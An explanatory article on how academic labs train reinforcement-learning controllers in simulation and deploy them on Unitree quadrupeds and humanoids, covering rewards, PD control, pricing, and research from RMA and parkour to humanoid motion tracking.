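# Unitree robots in academic robot learning research

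## How a controller trained in simulation is put on a Unitree robot

Unitree Robotics, founded in Hangzhou in 2016, makes four-legged and humanoid robots. Researchers often use its Go2, a quadruped with twelve motorised leg joints, and its G1, a humanoid with 23 or 29 joints depending on the version. Universities and company laboratories buy them mainly to test whether a controller that works in simulation also works on a physical robot.

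Most such controllers come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. The result is a policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings into joint commands. Trial and error on a physical robot is slow and breaks things, so researchers train the policy in a physics simulator and then run it on the robot. They call that step sim-to-real transfer, or zero-shot transfer if the policy gets no further training on the robot.

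Unitree provides free software for the whole process. The README (introductory file) of its package Unitree RL Gym, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, divides the work into four stages: Train, Play, Sim2Sim and Sim2Real. This section uses a Go2 policy to explain training because it is the simplest to follow. It uses the G1 for the last two stages because Unitree's examples of them cover only its humanoids.

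### What the policy reads and what it commands

At each decision, the Go2 policy takes in 48 numbers and outputs 12. The package's base configuration file sets both figures, and *【宇树机器人强化学习】(四):Go2基础训练以及参数调节与解析*, a Chinese programmer's walkthrough of Go2 training, reprints and annotates the file. The documentation of LeggedGym-Ex, a framework that extends the same older code, lists the inputs. Three numbers each describe the body's linear velocity, its rate of turning, the direction of gravity relative to the body, and the velocity the operator has commanded. The rest are the twelve joint angles, the twelve joint speeds and the policy's twelve previous outputs. The inputs do not include a camera image or a map of the ground.

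No sensor on a legged robot directly measures one of those inputs, the linear velocity of the body, so software has to estimate it from accelerations and leg movements. Unitree's later G1 configuration omits this input. The *Parameter Tuning Guide* for that configuration gives an input of 480 numbers, 96 for each of five successive time steps. Of each 96, 87 are the angles, speeds and previous outputs for 29 joints, and the other nine are the turning rate, the gravity direction and the command. The network has to infer the robot's velocity from this short history.

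The outputs are not motor torques. Each one is an offset from the angle at which that joint normally stands:

target angle = default angle + action scale × output

A PD controller, a fast loop that turns a target joint angle into motor torque, does the rest:

torque = kp × (target angle − angle) − kd × joint speed

The first term acts like a spring with stiffness kp that pulls the joint towards its target, and the second acts like a shock absorber. A Go2 configuration file listed in the blog post *基于gym的go2模型替代训练测试* sets kp to 20 newton-metres per radian, kd to 0.5 newton-metre-seconds per radian and the action scale to 0.25. Genesis' *Training a locomotion policy with RL*, a Go2 tutorial for a different simulator, uses the same three values.

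For example, the front left thigh joint has a default angle of 0.8 radians in that file. If the policy outputs 0.6, the target angle becomes 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.95 radians. If the joint is at rest at 0.8 radians, the torque is 20 × 0.15 = 3 newton-metres. Once the joint has reached 0.94 radians and is moving at 1 radian per second, the spring term adds 0.2 newton-metres and the damping term subtracts 0.5, so the motor is already braking with 0.3 newton-metres.

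These gains are low, so a joint must stay half a radian short of its target angle to hold a steady 10 newton-metres against the robot's weight. The policy therefore often has to output an angle that the leg will never reach, and the target serves as an indirect way to set the torque.

The PD loop runs faster than the policy. *GLoRI* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives typical timings for a G1. Its simulator advances in steps of 0.002 seconds, and the policy makes one decision every ten steps, or 50 a second. Unitree's base configuration also makes 50 decisions a second, but it uses longer steps of 0.005 seconds and makes a decision every four.

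### Training on thousands of robots at once

Training takes place in Isaac Gym, an NVIDIA simulator that runs the physics on a graphics card. The base configuration simulates 4,096 copies of the robot at once. Every ten seconds, each copy receives a new random command to move at most 1 metre per second forwards, backwards or sideways. A trial lasts 20 seconds, or ends early if the robot's trunk hits the ground.

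The reward is a weighted sum. For the Go2, the base file and the Go2 file together give these main terms:

| What the term measures | Weight |
|---|---|
| Match to the commanded linear velocity | 1.0 |
| Match to the commanded turning rate | 0.5 |
| Time each foot spends in the air | 1.0 |
| Vertical velocity of the body | −2.0 |
| Rolling and pitching | −0.05 |
| Thigh or calf touching something | −1.0 |
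| Joint close to its mechanical limit | −10.0 |
| Change in output from one decision to the next | −0.01 |
| Motor torque | −0.0002 |

The weights are hard to compare because the quantities they multiply have different units and sizes. The velocity term has the form exp(−error²/0.25), so a robot that misses its commanded speed by 0.1 metres per second still receives 96% of the reward for this term, while one that misses by 0.5 receives 37%. Only the first three rows add reward. The others are penalties, included because a policy rewarded only for matching speed tends to move jerkily, in ways that would overheat or break a physical motor. The code also resets any negative total to zero. Without that rule, a policy early in training that loses reward at every step would score higher by falling over at once and ending the trial.

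The algorithm that turns rewards into a better network is nearly always PPO (proximal policy optimization). It trains two networks. The actor is the policy itself. The critic predicts how much reward will follow from the present state. During training the actor's outputs carry random noise, so the robots try slightly different things, and whenever an action turns out better than the critic predicted, PPO makes that action more likely. The difference between outcome and prediction is the advantage, A. If ρ is the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, PPO maximises the average of

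min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, the policy gains nothing by making it likelier still in that round. The cap matters because the data came from the old policy and are a poor guide to a very different one.

Each round of the base configuration collects 24 decisions from every robot, or 98,304 in all, and the default run has 1,500 rounds. That comes to about 147 million decisions, or 34 days of walking, although each simulated robot walks for only 12 minutes. Training runs on ordinary hardware. In its G1 training guide, Unitree recommends an NVIDIA RTX gaming card with more than 8 gigabytes of memory.

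The Go2 walkthrough includes a log from a training run with only 40 robots. After 300 rounds, the average reward was 0.06, and the noise in the actor's outputs had not shrunk from its starting value. The average trial lasted 367 decisions out of a possible 1,000, so the typical robot fell after about seven seconds. The walkthrough describes this trial length as a sign of stability, which seems too generous. The log covers a single run stopped a fifth of the way through, and there is no matching run with 4,096 robots for comparison.

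### Why the simulator is wrong, and what training does about it

A policy can exploit anything in the simulator, including errors in how it models motors. *Tutorial 3*, a lesson on actuator modelling from the Menlo forum, explains that a spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the one driving it, so the available torque falls as the joint speeds up. A simulator that applies whatever torque the PD formula outputs will give the policy more torque at high speed than the physical motor can deliver. Other errors come from friction between foot and floor, the robot's exact mass (which changes when someone mounts a computer on it), delays in the electronics and noisy sensors.

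Measuring all of this on each robot would be tedious, so researchers use domain randomization, which means varying friction, mass, motor strength and similar quantities during training so that the policy tolerates the real values. Unitree's base configuration randomizes relatively little. It draws the friction coefficient from 0.5 to 1.25, adds noise to the sensor readings and shoves each robot every 15 seconds, changing its velocity by up to 1 metre per second. An option to change the body's mass by up to a kilogram is off by default. Xu and colleagues go further for the G1 by varying gravity, the centre of mass and motor strength (between 80% and 120% of nominal), and by pulling on the robot's hands and other extremities with up to 20 newtons. Domain randomization only covers errors that researchers thought to include, and a policy trained on very wide ranges usually ends up cautious.

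The base file also contains settings for slopes and stairs, but they have no effect in Unitree RL Gym. According to the walkthrough, the function that builds the simulated world always creates a flat floor. Anyone who wants to use this package to train a Go2 to climb stairs has to add the terrain code back.

### From the simulator to the floor

Play, the second stage, runs the finished policy in Isaac Gym so a person can watch it. It also exports the actor as a single file, without the critic, which was only needed for training.

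The next step is the sim-to-sim test, which runs the policy in a second simulator before anyone tries it on hardware. Unitree uses MuJoCo, an open-source physics engine from Google DeepMind. MuJoCo and Isaac Gym compute contacts differently, so a gait that depends on some quirk of Isaac Gym should stumble in this test, where it can't damage the robot.

GLoRI shows how much a controller's performance can drop when it moves from one simulator to another. It is a policy for whole-body control, which coordinates legs, waist and arms together. It learned by motion tracking, which means following reference movements, mostly recorded from people, while keeping its balance. Xu and colleagues report that in Isaac Gym it completed 100% of movements absent from its training data, with an average position error of 6.44 centimetres. In MuJoCo, with no retraining, completion fell to 93.9% and the error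 rose to 7.53 centimetres. The error in the position of the robot's root, its central reference point, rose from 1.52 to 3.14 centimetres. On a physical G1, the policy succeeded in 7 of 9 attempts at carrying a box, picking up a bag and picking up a pillow, but nine attempts are too few to say much about reliability. The team also had to mount a VIVE virtual-reality tracker on the G1, because the robot has no onboard positioning system good enough for this controller.

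Deployment takes only a few steps. SafeRoboticsLab's *Go2 Mjlab Princeton*, a Princeton group's modified copy of Unitree's newest training package, includes Unitree's instructions, which begin with the robot hanging from a support. The operator switches it on, waits until the motors go limp, and presses two buttons on the hand controller to enter debug mode, in which the joints resist movement but do nothing else. The operator then starts the control program on a computer connected by Ethernet cable. The same compiled program controls both the simulated robot and the physical one, and the operator changes only the name of the network connection.

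From then on the user's program commands each joint directly, replacing the manufacturer's walking controller. In the instructions for another of its packages, Unitree tells users to make sure the on-board control program is closed first, because otherwise the two programs would send conflicting commands to the same motors. With that program closed, no factory software can keep the robot upright if the new policy fails, which is why the support is needed.

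### Where the code comes from

Very little of the learning code in Unitree RL Gym originated at Unitree. The company credits legged_gym as the foundation of its training code and rsl_rl for the PPO implementation, both from the Robotic Systems Lab at ETH Zurich. The sample legged_gym configuration shown by Context7, an index of code documentation, has the same 4,096 robots, 48 observations and 12 actions.

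Nikita Rudin and colleagues at ETH Zurich and NVIDIA described the method in 2021 in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy for flat ground in under four minutes and one for rough ground in about twenty, far faster than earlier work, on a single workstation graphics card. They ran the result on ANYmal, a Swiss quadruped. The Zurich code, legged_gym, came out in October 2021 and Unitree's version in October 2023, according to *Hunamoid Gym学习*, a Chinese programmer's notes on a related package. The original code already supported one Unitree robot, the A1 quadruped.

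Unitree has since released two successors. Unitree RL Lab moves training to Isaac Lab, which NVIDIA describes as an open-source modular framework for training robot policies. It still tests policies in MuJoCo, and it supports the Go2, the G1 and an older humanoid, the H1. Unitree RL Mjlab trains in MuJoCo and supports more robots, including the H2 humanoid. Its workflow has three stages, with no separate Sim2Sim stage.

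With RL Mjlab, Unitree still recommends testing the policy in a simulator before deployment, but the test now uses MuJoCo, the same physics engine the policy was trained on. The test will catch a bug in the control program or a joint mapped to the wrong output, but is much less likely to catch a policy that relies on MuJoCo's errors.

The Princeton copy gives an idea of current training times. It adds a parkour task in which the Go2 uses vision, and 15,000 rounds of training took four hours on a consumer RTX 4070 card with 256 simulated robots. The rough-ground policy of 2021 received the height of the ground at a grid of points around the robot instead of camera images.

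### What "open" means

On its GitHub page Unitree lists the three training packages, a MuJoCo simulator set up for its robots, tools for steering them with a virtual-reality headset, and the SDK (software development kit), the code through which a user's program reads the robot's sensors and commands its joints. It also publishes models of the robots themselves. These are more than drawings: Unitree notes that the files include mass, inertia and joint limits, without which nobody could simulate the machines properly. Unitree RL Gym carries the permissive BSD 3-Clause licence, so a laboratory may change it and build on it. (Unitree's README adds that users must disclose modifications, a condition that the standard text of that licence does not contain.)

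Unitree's GitHub list includes no source code for the factory walking controller, the software that makes a new Go2 or G1 walk out of the box. The teaching example unitree_guide, which accompanies a textbook that Unitree published, is a different program. According to Unitree's *SDK Introduction* for the G1, the SDK provides interfaces for basic motor control and for higher-level motion. A researcher can therefore command the factory controller to walk forwards, or switch it off and replace it, but can't inspect or retrain it. When a paper reports outperforming the factory controller, the comparison is with software that researchers can't examine and that a firmware update may change. Unitree also supplies a kit that wraps the motors' communication protocol, but the GitHub list includes no motor firmware.

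Access also depends on which version a laboratory buys. Unitree sells several of its robots in a basic version and in an EDU version for education and research. According to the retailer RobotShop's *How do I program Unitree robots?*, the EDU versions of the Go2, G1, R1 and H2 have the hardware and access needed for custom development, while the basic versions are for demonstration and remote control. The table of G1 models in Unitree's SDK documentation is consistent with this, as it names only EDU versions. The larger A2 and B2 quadrupeds, built for industry, are programmable as standard, according to RobotShop's *Which Unitree robot dogs are programmable and which are not?*.

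The German distributor MYBOTSHOP says the Go2 Pro is not programmable, though its name can mislead buyers into thinking it is the professional model. The distributor gave this answer in a forum thread, Emiske, in *[Unitree Go2 Pro] / unitree_sdk2 / Can not run example code*, to a customer who had bought the robot and could not run Unitree's example code. A Go2 Pro owner can still download every training package and train a Go2 policy in simulation, but has no supported way to put it on the robot.

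## To 2023: affordable four-legged robots reach university labs

Before 2020, few laboratories could test a walking policy on a physical robot, because capable four-legged robots were expensive or not for sale. NYU Tandon's *Open-source, low-cost, quadruped robot makes sophisticated robotics available to all* puts the cost of such a robot at $50,000 or more. The article introduces Solo 8, a cheaper, open-source robot that laboratories can assemble themselves.

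MIT's Biomimetic Robotics Laboratory built its own robot, the Mini Cheetah. The laboratory and the company NAVER donated the Mini Cheetah used in *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning* (Margolis, Yang and colleagues, 2022), and the laboratory also helped with the hardware. ETH Zurich had ANYmal, which *Extreme Parkour with Legged Robots* (Cheng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes as an industry-standard robot that is much more expensive than Unitree's A1. Boston Dynamics began selling Spot in 2020 for $74,500, according to Gizmodo's *For $2,700, You Too Can Have Your Very Own Robot Dog*.

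Spot seems to have mattered little to this line of research. *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) lists the nine learning experiments closest to its topic, including its own. Four used the A1, three used the Minitaur (a simpler robot with two motors per leg), two used ANYmal, and none used Spot. In seven of the nine, the policy set target angles for the joints, so the researchers needed to command each joint directly (low-level control). The paper describes the A1 as close to ANYmal in physical ability and close to the Minitaur in accessibility.

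### What Unitree charged

Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, built his first quadruped, XDog, for his master's thesis at Shanghai University, according to Understanding AI. Unitree says advance sales of its first commercial quadruped, Laikago, took place in 2017. New Atlas reports that a later version weighed 22 kilograms, could carry 9 kilograms and had a top speed of 1.4 metres per second.

The A1 followed in 2020. It was smaller and faster, with a top speed of 3.3 metres per second. CnTechPost's *Meet Unitree A1* (2020) reported a price of no more than $10,000, less than a seventh of Spot's.

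The Go1 came out in 2021 in three versions. KrASIA's *Unitree Robotics develops personal robot dogs that can jog with you* lists the Air at $2,700, the standard Go1 at $3,500 and the Edu at $8,500. The robot weighed 12 kilograms, carried 3 to 5 kilograms and ran at up to 4.7 metres per second. Its battery lasted about an hour at a jog. Wang told Ackerman, in *Unitree's Go1 Robot Dog Looks Pretty Great, Costs Just USD 2700*, that the price was low because the company had worked on the hardware for six or seven years, putting more staff and money into it than into software.

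The $2,700 price that news coverage focused on understates research costs. Unitree's shop added $1,000 for shipping and warned American buyers of a 25% duty, which brings their total to about $4,375. More importantly, the main Go1 experiment described below used the Edu version, which cost only 15% less than an A1.

Unitree repeated the pattern with the Go2 in July 2023. Automated Warehouse's *Unitree launches new personal quadruped for $1600* lists the Air at $1,600 and the Pro at $2,800. The Edu, the version laboratories need, added foot force sensors and offered a larger battery and an NVIDIA Jetson Orin computer as options.

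### RMA: inferring the terrain from recent motion

A policy trained with domain randomization tends to be cautious because it can't distinguish ice from carpet, or a full load from none. In *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) had the A1 estimate these conditions as it walked. They trained two networks, one after the other, entirely in simulation.

The first is the base policy. During training it receives information that only a simulator can provide: the robot's load and where it sits, the strength of each of the twelve motors, the friction and the height of the ground. That makes 17 numbers, e, which a small encoder μ compresses to eight, z. The base policy π then chooses the joint targets:

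z = μ(e)

joint targets = π(current state, previous joint targets, z)

Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together, so z comes to encode the features of the surroundings that should affect how the robot walks. Training took 1.2 billion simulated steps, or about 24 hours on a desktop computer.

A physical robot has no access to e. It does have a record of what it told its joints to do and what they then did, and the same command produces a different movement on oil than on concrete. The second network, the adaptation module φ, therefore estimates z from the last 50 states and commands, which cover half a second:

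estimated z = φ(last 50 states and commands)

The true z is available in simulation, so the module is trained by ordinary supervised learning to minimise the squared difference between its estimate and the true value. During this stage the simulated robot walks using the module's estimates. These are bad at first, so the module also learns from stumbles, which would be rare if the robot always had the correct z. This stage took three hours.

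On the A1, the base policy runs 100 times a second and uses the latest estimate from the adaptation module, which runs 10 times a second. The team chose different rates partly because the A1's onboard computer was too weak to run both at full speed.

In simulation, RMA succeeded in 73.5% of trials, compared with 62.4% for a policy trained with domain randomization alone and 76.2% for one given the true z. Estimating z therefore provided about four-fifths of the improvement gained from knowing it exactly. With RMA, the physical A1 stepped down a 15-centimetre drop in 80% of trials and crossed an oily sheet, with plastic wrapped around its feet, in 90%. It carried up to 12 kilograms, its own weight, with a high success rate, while under Unitree's factory controller it began to sag at about 8 kilograms. It succeeded in 70% of trials on stairs along a hiking trail, although training had included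 no stairs.

The indoor figures come from only five trials per task. Some of the competing controllers' poor scores come from just two, because the team stopped early when a method failed badly, to spare the robot. The robot also could not see, so sudden drops on stairs, or rocks that blocked several legs at once, could still make it fall. Kumar and colleagues concluded that a reliable walker would need a camera.

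### Learning to walk without a simulator

In 2022, two Berkeley teams trained the A1 by trial and error on the physical robot, without simulation. Their algorithms had to learn far more from each second of experience than PPO, which discards its data after each round. The algorithm in *A Walk in the Park* stores all its data and learns from it repeatedly. The robot took 20 actions a second, and after each one the algorithm updated the critic 20 times on a laptop with a gaming graphics card. So much reuse normally makes the critic overestimate the value of actions, but standard techniques for stabilising neural networks prevented this.

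The A1 learned to walk in about 20 minutes, from roughly 20,000 actions. Smith and colleagues repeated the experiment four times on foam mats and then trained the robot from scratch on a mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail. It helped that they limited how far each joint could move and used an existing policy to stand the robot up after each fall. Without the joint limits, a simulated A1 made no progress.

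The reward at first measured forward speed relative to the robot's own body, and the A1 learned to dive onto its head because falling nose first counted as fast forward motion. The team changed the reward to measure speed along the ground. Outdoors, they had to rely on an onboard speed estimate, which was much less accurate than a virtual-reality tracker and consistently too low.

In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) set their A1 a harder task, starting it on its back with no ready-made policy to help it up. Their algorithm, Dreamer, trains a world model, a network that predicts the sensor readings and reward that will follow a given action. Dreamer then trains the policy mostly on short sequences predicted by this model, thousands at a time, while the robot keeps collecting real data. After five minutes the A1 could roll over, after 25 it could stand, and after about an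 hour it walked. The researchers then pushed it with a pole, and within ten minutes it had learned to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones.

The result comes from a single training run. Wu and colleagues also warn that hours of learning wear out a robot, and filtered out rapid changes in the commands to protect the motors. Both teams thanked colleagues for help with a printed protective shell for the A1. *A Walk in the Park* trained the robot in twenty minutes, compared with 24 hours for RMA, but each run taught it only to walk forward on one surface, whereas RMA produced a policy for many surfaces and loads.

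### Many gaits in one policy

A policy trained with reinforcement learning normally learns one way to walk, and if that gait fails on stairs, researchers have to change the reward and train again. In *Walk These Ways*, Margolis and Agrawal (2022) trained a single policy for the Go1 Edu that can walk in many ways, and a person can choose among them while the robot is moving.

The policy receives the usual speed command plus eight numbers. Three set the timing between the feet, and the other five set the stepping frequency, body height, body pitch, stance width and how high the feet swing. If all three timing offsets are zero, the four feet land together and the robot hops. Setting one offset to half a cycle produces a trot, a bound or a pace, depending on which one. During training, the program draws these settings at random and penalises the robot for departing from them.

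Margolis and Agrawal trained the controller in Isaac Gym, on flat ground only. To make the simulated motors behave more like the Go1's, they trained a separate network to predict the torque the real motors deliver, and they added the 20-millisecond delay they had measured. An operator could make the physical robot lift its feet higher to climb stairs, lower its body to crawl under a 22-centimetre bar, or widen its stance just before someone shoved it. The Go1 also leapt 60 centimetres and danced to a jazz song.

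These physical tests are demonstrations, with no success rates reported. The measured gains come from simulation and are modest. On platforms up to 16 centimetres high, the trot lasted 88% of the maximum time, compared with 83% for a policy trained without gait settings. The gains came with some loss of sprinting performance, and the controller needed a human pilot who could see what was ahead.

### Parkour

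In September 2023 two teams used cameras to get the A1 over obstacles taller than itself. A simulated robot that keeps walking into a solid box may never discover climbing, so Zhuang, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Parkour Learning*, trained theirs in two stages. They first let the robot pass through obstacles but penalized it for how much of its body did so, then made the obstacles solid. Without the first stage, the success rate for both climbing and leaping was zero.

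This produced five specialist policies, for climbing, leaping, crawling, squeezing sideways and running, all of which relied on exact obstacle measurements from the simulator. The team then trained one policy to imitate all five using only a depth camera and the joint sensors. With this policy, a physical A1 climbed a 40-centimetre obstacle and leapt a 60-centimetre gap, each in eight of ten trials. The same training procedure worked for the Go1.

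Zhuang and colleagues had to work within the hardware's limits. The onboard computer could process only ten depth images a second, and the training allowed for a delay of 0.2 to 0.26 seconds, during which a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 20 to 26 centimetres. They also capped the torque at 25 newton-metres, although the motors can briefly reach 33.5, by limiting how far the target angle could be from the joint's current angle. With their stiffness of 50, the limit for a joint at rest was half a radian.

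Cheng and colleagues trained one policy for all their obstacles. They mainly rewarded the robot for its speed towards the next waypoint, up to a set maximum. When they rewarded speed relative to the robot's body instead, the simulated robot learned to walk around hurdles. In a second stage, the policy learned to choose its own direction from the camera image. This mattered for jumping between tilted ramps, where a trained operator could not turn the robot quickly enough with a joystick. The A1 jumped onto a 50-centimetre box, crossed an 80-centimetre gap and walked on its front legs. The team measured each success rate on the physical robot over five trials.

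### How much the cheap robots mattered

ANYmal results from the same years show that the method did not depend on Unitree robots. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained a policy in simulation and used it directly on mud, snow, rubble and running water, nine months before RMA. Rudin and colleagues, also working on ANYmal, developed the fast training on graphics cards that *Walk These Ways* and both parkour projects used. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) combined vision with touch, and four ANYmals covered more than 1,700 metres of underground courses without a fall. None of the A1 and Go1 experiments described here shows comparable endurance.

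In parkour the two robots were close. Cheng and colleagues compare obstacle sizes relative to each robot's body:

| Work | Robot | Climb (body heights) | Gap (body lengths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ANYmal Parkour* | ANYmal C | 2 | 1.5 |
| *Robot Parkour Learning* | A1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| *Extreme Parkour* | A1 | 2 | 2 |

The ANYmal row refers to *ANYmal Parkour* (Hoeller, Rudin and colleagues, 2023). This scale favours the A1, because a small robot needs less energy per kilogram than a large one to rise by twice its own height.

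Unitree's robots allowed more laboratories to do this research. Margolis and Agrawal used a donated Mini Cheetah for their May 2022 paper and a Go1, which any laboratory could order, for their December paper. Teams at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford published research using the A1 without building a robot first. American military research funders supported five of the six A1 and Go1 experiments described here, all except *DayDreamer*. The robots' weaknesses also influenced the algorithms. RMA runs at two speeds because of the limits of the A1's computer, and Cheng and colleagues avoided building a terrain map because the A1's noisy camera would have filled it with errors.

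Training a parkour policy has since come to require less computation. Cheng and colleagues needed just under 20 hours on an RTX 3090, a high-end graphics card, while the Princeton group trained its Go2 policy in four hours on a less powerful one. The obstacles differ, however, and the shorter training time does not show that the policy works on the physical robot. Researchers are also still studying the motors. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026) aims for higher running speeds by simulating them more accurately. Margolis and Agrawal had to correct the same part of the simulator for the Go1.

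## 2023 to 2026: humanoids and whole-body control

Unitree introduced its first humanoid, the H1, in August 2023. It stood about 1.8 metres tall, weighed about 47 kilograms, had 19 joints and cost around $90,000. The G1 followed in May 2024. It was about 1.3 metres tall and weighed 35 kilograms, and the basic version cost $16,000.

Laboratories could order both, unlike Boston Dynamics' Atlas, Tesla's Optimus and Figure's robots, which their makers kept for their own development and for selected industrial customers. The G1 is also small enough for two people to lift back onto its support after a fall.

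As with the Go1, laboratories don't pay the advertised price, because the basic G1 is not meant for custom programming. The same holds for the G1+, an upgrade with two neck joints and stronger arm motors. TechNode's *Unitree launches upgraded G1+ humanoid robot with six major upgrades* (2026) gives a Chinese price of RMB 95,000 for the standard G1+, while buyers of the EDU version have to ask Unitree's sales staff for a price.

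### From a person's movement to the robot's joints

The Go2 policy described earlier learned from a reward that researchers wrote for walking. A humanoid that also has to crouch, dance and lift boxes would need a new reward for each skill, whereas motion tracking can use one reward for all of them.

For *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026) built YAHMP, an open-source version of the whole process for the G1. They started with two public collections of human motion capture, removed unsuitable clips, and set aside 1,024 of the remaining 12,175 movements for testing.

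The next step is retargeting, which converts a person's movement into angles for the robot's joints. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *FRoM-W1*, do this in two stages for the H1 and G1. They first fit a standard digital human body to the recorded points. If a bone points in direction t in the digital body's resting pose and in direction p in the recording, the joint above it must turn by

θ = arccos(t · p / (|t| |p|))

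around an axis perpendicular to both. Several bones meet at the pelvis, and one rotation rarely fits them all, so the program takes the rotation with the smallest total squared error. In the second stage, an optimiser searches for the robot joint angles that best reproduce the digital body's pose. It treats the fingers separately and matches the positions of their tips.

Retargeting involves compromises. In *InterMimicGen*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared four retargeting methods on 537 recordings of people handling boxes and suitcases, using a G1 with rigid hands. Their own method gave the smoothest movement but preserved only 83% of the hand contacts, compared with 95% for the best method on that measure. It also let the robot sink deepest into the object, by an average of 2 centimetres.

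Even a good retargeted movement is only a list of poses, and a robot that just played it back would probably fall. Reinforcement learning has to find joint commands that follow the poses while keeping the robot upright. YAHMP's policy receives the robot's own state, the current pose and velocities from the recording, and the last ten steps of both. Its reward has terms for matching the recording's trunk position, limb positions, joint angles and speeds, and each term shrinks with error in the same way as the Go2's velocity term. The policy receives 89% of the maximum trunk-position reward when the trunk is 10 centimetres off and 37% when it is 30 centimetres off. The trial ends if the body strays too far from the recording. Movements that the policy tracks badly come up more often in later training.

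The outputs also differ from the Go2's:

target angle = recorded angle + action scale × output

The Go2 formula starts from a fixed standing posture, while here an output of zero makes the joint aim at the angle in the recording, so the network only has to learn corrections. PD control and deployment work much as they do with Unitree's own packages.

### From copying an operator to one policy for many movements

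*HumanPlus* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of using motion tracking to teach the H1 tasks. The Stanford team added wrist joints and hands, which brought the robot to 33 degrees of freedom, and trained a tracking policy in simulation on 40 hours of human movement. A person then stood in front of a single camera and the H1 copied them in real time. The team used this to record up to 40 demonstrations of each task, and trained a second policy to do the task from the robot's own cameras. This policy succeeded in 60% to 100% of attempts, depending on the task, and the tasks included folding a sweatshirt, and putting on a shoe before standing up and walking.

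Fast movements expose the simulator's errors more than slow ones. In *ASAP* (2025), He, Gao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and NVIDIA used recordings of the physical G1 to correct the simulator. They first trained tracking policies in the usual way, ran them on the robot and recorded what happened. When they replayed the same commands in simulation, the simulated robot drifted away from the recording. They therefore trained a second network, Δ, to adjust each command so that the simulator reproduced the real movement:

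next state = simulator(state, command + Δ(state, command))

They then froze Δ and continued training the policy in this corrected simulator. The physical robot runs the policy without Δ, since its motors already produce the errors that Δ imitates. The method cut tracking error by up to about half.

Collecting the real data overheated motors and damaged two G1s. With little data, the team learned a correction for only the four ankle joints of the physical robot, where the G1's mechanical linkage made the simulator especially inaccurate.

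Overheating also limited a company team from Tokyo that raced a G1 in Beijing in August 2026. Inami, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid*, report that at first the firmware shut down the motors after about 50 metres of running, and the robot fell. They penalised hip torque in training, attached metal plates to carry heat away and slowed the robot whenever a motor driver passed 120°C. The G1 then ran 100 metres in 24.3 seconds. Only seven of the 35 entrants finished the 1,500 metres, and the G1 came seventh.

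Inami and colleagues built on Unitree's open training code, but wrote a replacement for the robot's built-in velocity estimate, which changed sign during every running step. Training could not overcome the firmware's temperature limit, so they had to plan each race around it.

By then researchers no longer needed a separate policy for each movement. NVIDIA's *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained one tracking policy on about 700 hours of human movement, using a network of up to 42 million parameters. Training took thousands of GPU hours. YAHMP's policy has fewer than a million parameters and trained for 25 hours on one RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card. Its training still involved 3.9 billion decisions, about 27 times as many as Unitree's default training run for the Go2.

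### What zero-shot transfer needs

Most papers on motion tracking compare complete systems, so it is hard to tell which parts matter. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman changed one part of YAHMP at a time and tested each version on the 1,024 movements they had set aside. The table gives the change in error for seven of these versions.

| Change to the standard version | Trunk orientation error | Joint angle error |
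|---|---|---|
| No history of recent steps | +50% | +10% |
| Recording supplies joint angles but not joint speeds | +14% | +8% |
| History of 20 steps, up from 10 | −7% | +4% |
| Outputs added to a fixed posture | −5% | +5% |
| Stiffer, hand-set PD gains | +8% | −3% |
| Random forces on the hands in training | +4% | +1% |
| Teacher network trained first | +8% | −6% |

A short history and the recorded joint speeds clearly help. The other differences are small and mostly mixed, and two training runs per version are too few to give them much weight. In the last row, first training a "teacher" on simulator-only information gained little, although many earlier systems do this, including the 2024 H1 controller OmniH2O. *Robot Parkour Learning* did much the same with its specialist policies.

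No version fell in any of the 1,024 tests, but this is limited evidence of robustness because Amadio and Mingo Hoffman trained and tested them in the same physics engine, MuJoCo, and did not push the robot during the tests.

Tracking error also misses the main effect of the PD gains. YAHMP's standard gains follow a rule from *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025), a Berkeley-led project on motion tracking. If I is the inertia that a joint's motor has to overcome within its own gearing, then

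kp = I × (2π × 10)²

action scale = 0.25 × maximum torque / kp

The first line makes stiffness proportional to that inertia. With the second, an output of 1 commands a quarter of any joint's maximum torque when the joint is at rest at the recorded angle, which is 22 newton-metres for the joint that swings the G1's thigh forward. The stiffer gains, set by hand as in several earlier projects, raised the highest torque in a crouch on the physical robot from 54.5 to 75.2 newton-metres. Average torque hardly changed, but the ankles oscillated visibly more.

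The standard policy ran on the physical G1 without further training. The robot walked, crouched and danced, and kept its balance when people pushed and dragged it. On a soft mattress it could crouch with both feet planted, but stable walking there would need special training. The paper gives no success rates for these demonstrations.

The team measured how far the elbow moved with 4 kilograms hanging from the hand. It moved 15.5 degrees under a policy trained normally and 6.6 degrees under one trained with random forces applied to the robot's hands. The second policy also held 6 kilograms, although the training forces never exceeded 20 newtons, the weight of about 2 kilograms. Each policy had only one run, but the gap is large. The simulated tests had shown almost no difference between the two, so a policy can track movements well in free space and still hold a load poorly.

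### A ready-made lower layer

Once one laboratory has published a tracking policy for the G1, another can use it and work on something else. InterMimicGen, from the University of Illinois and NVIDIA, is an attempt to get more data on people handling objects. Tracking policies often fail at such tasks if the object moves by a few centimetres, and recording a person handling it at every possible position would take far too long.

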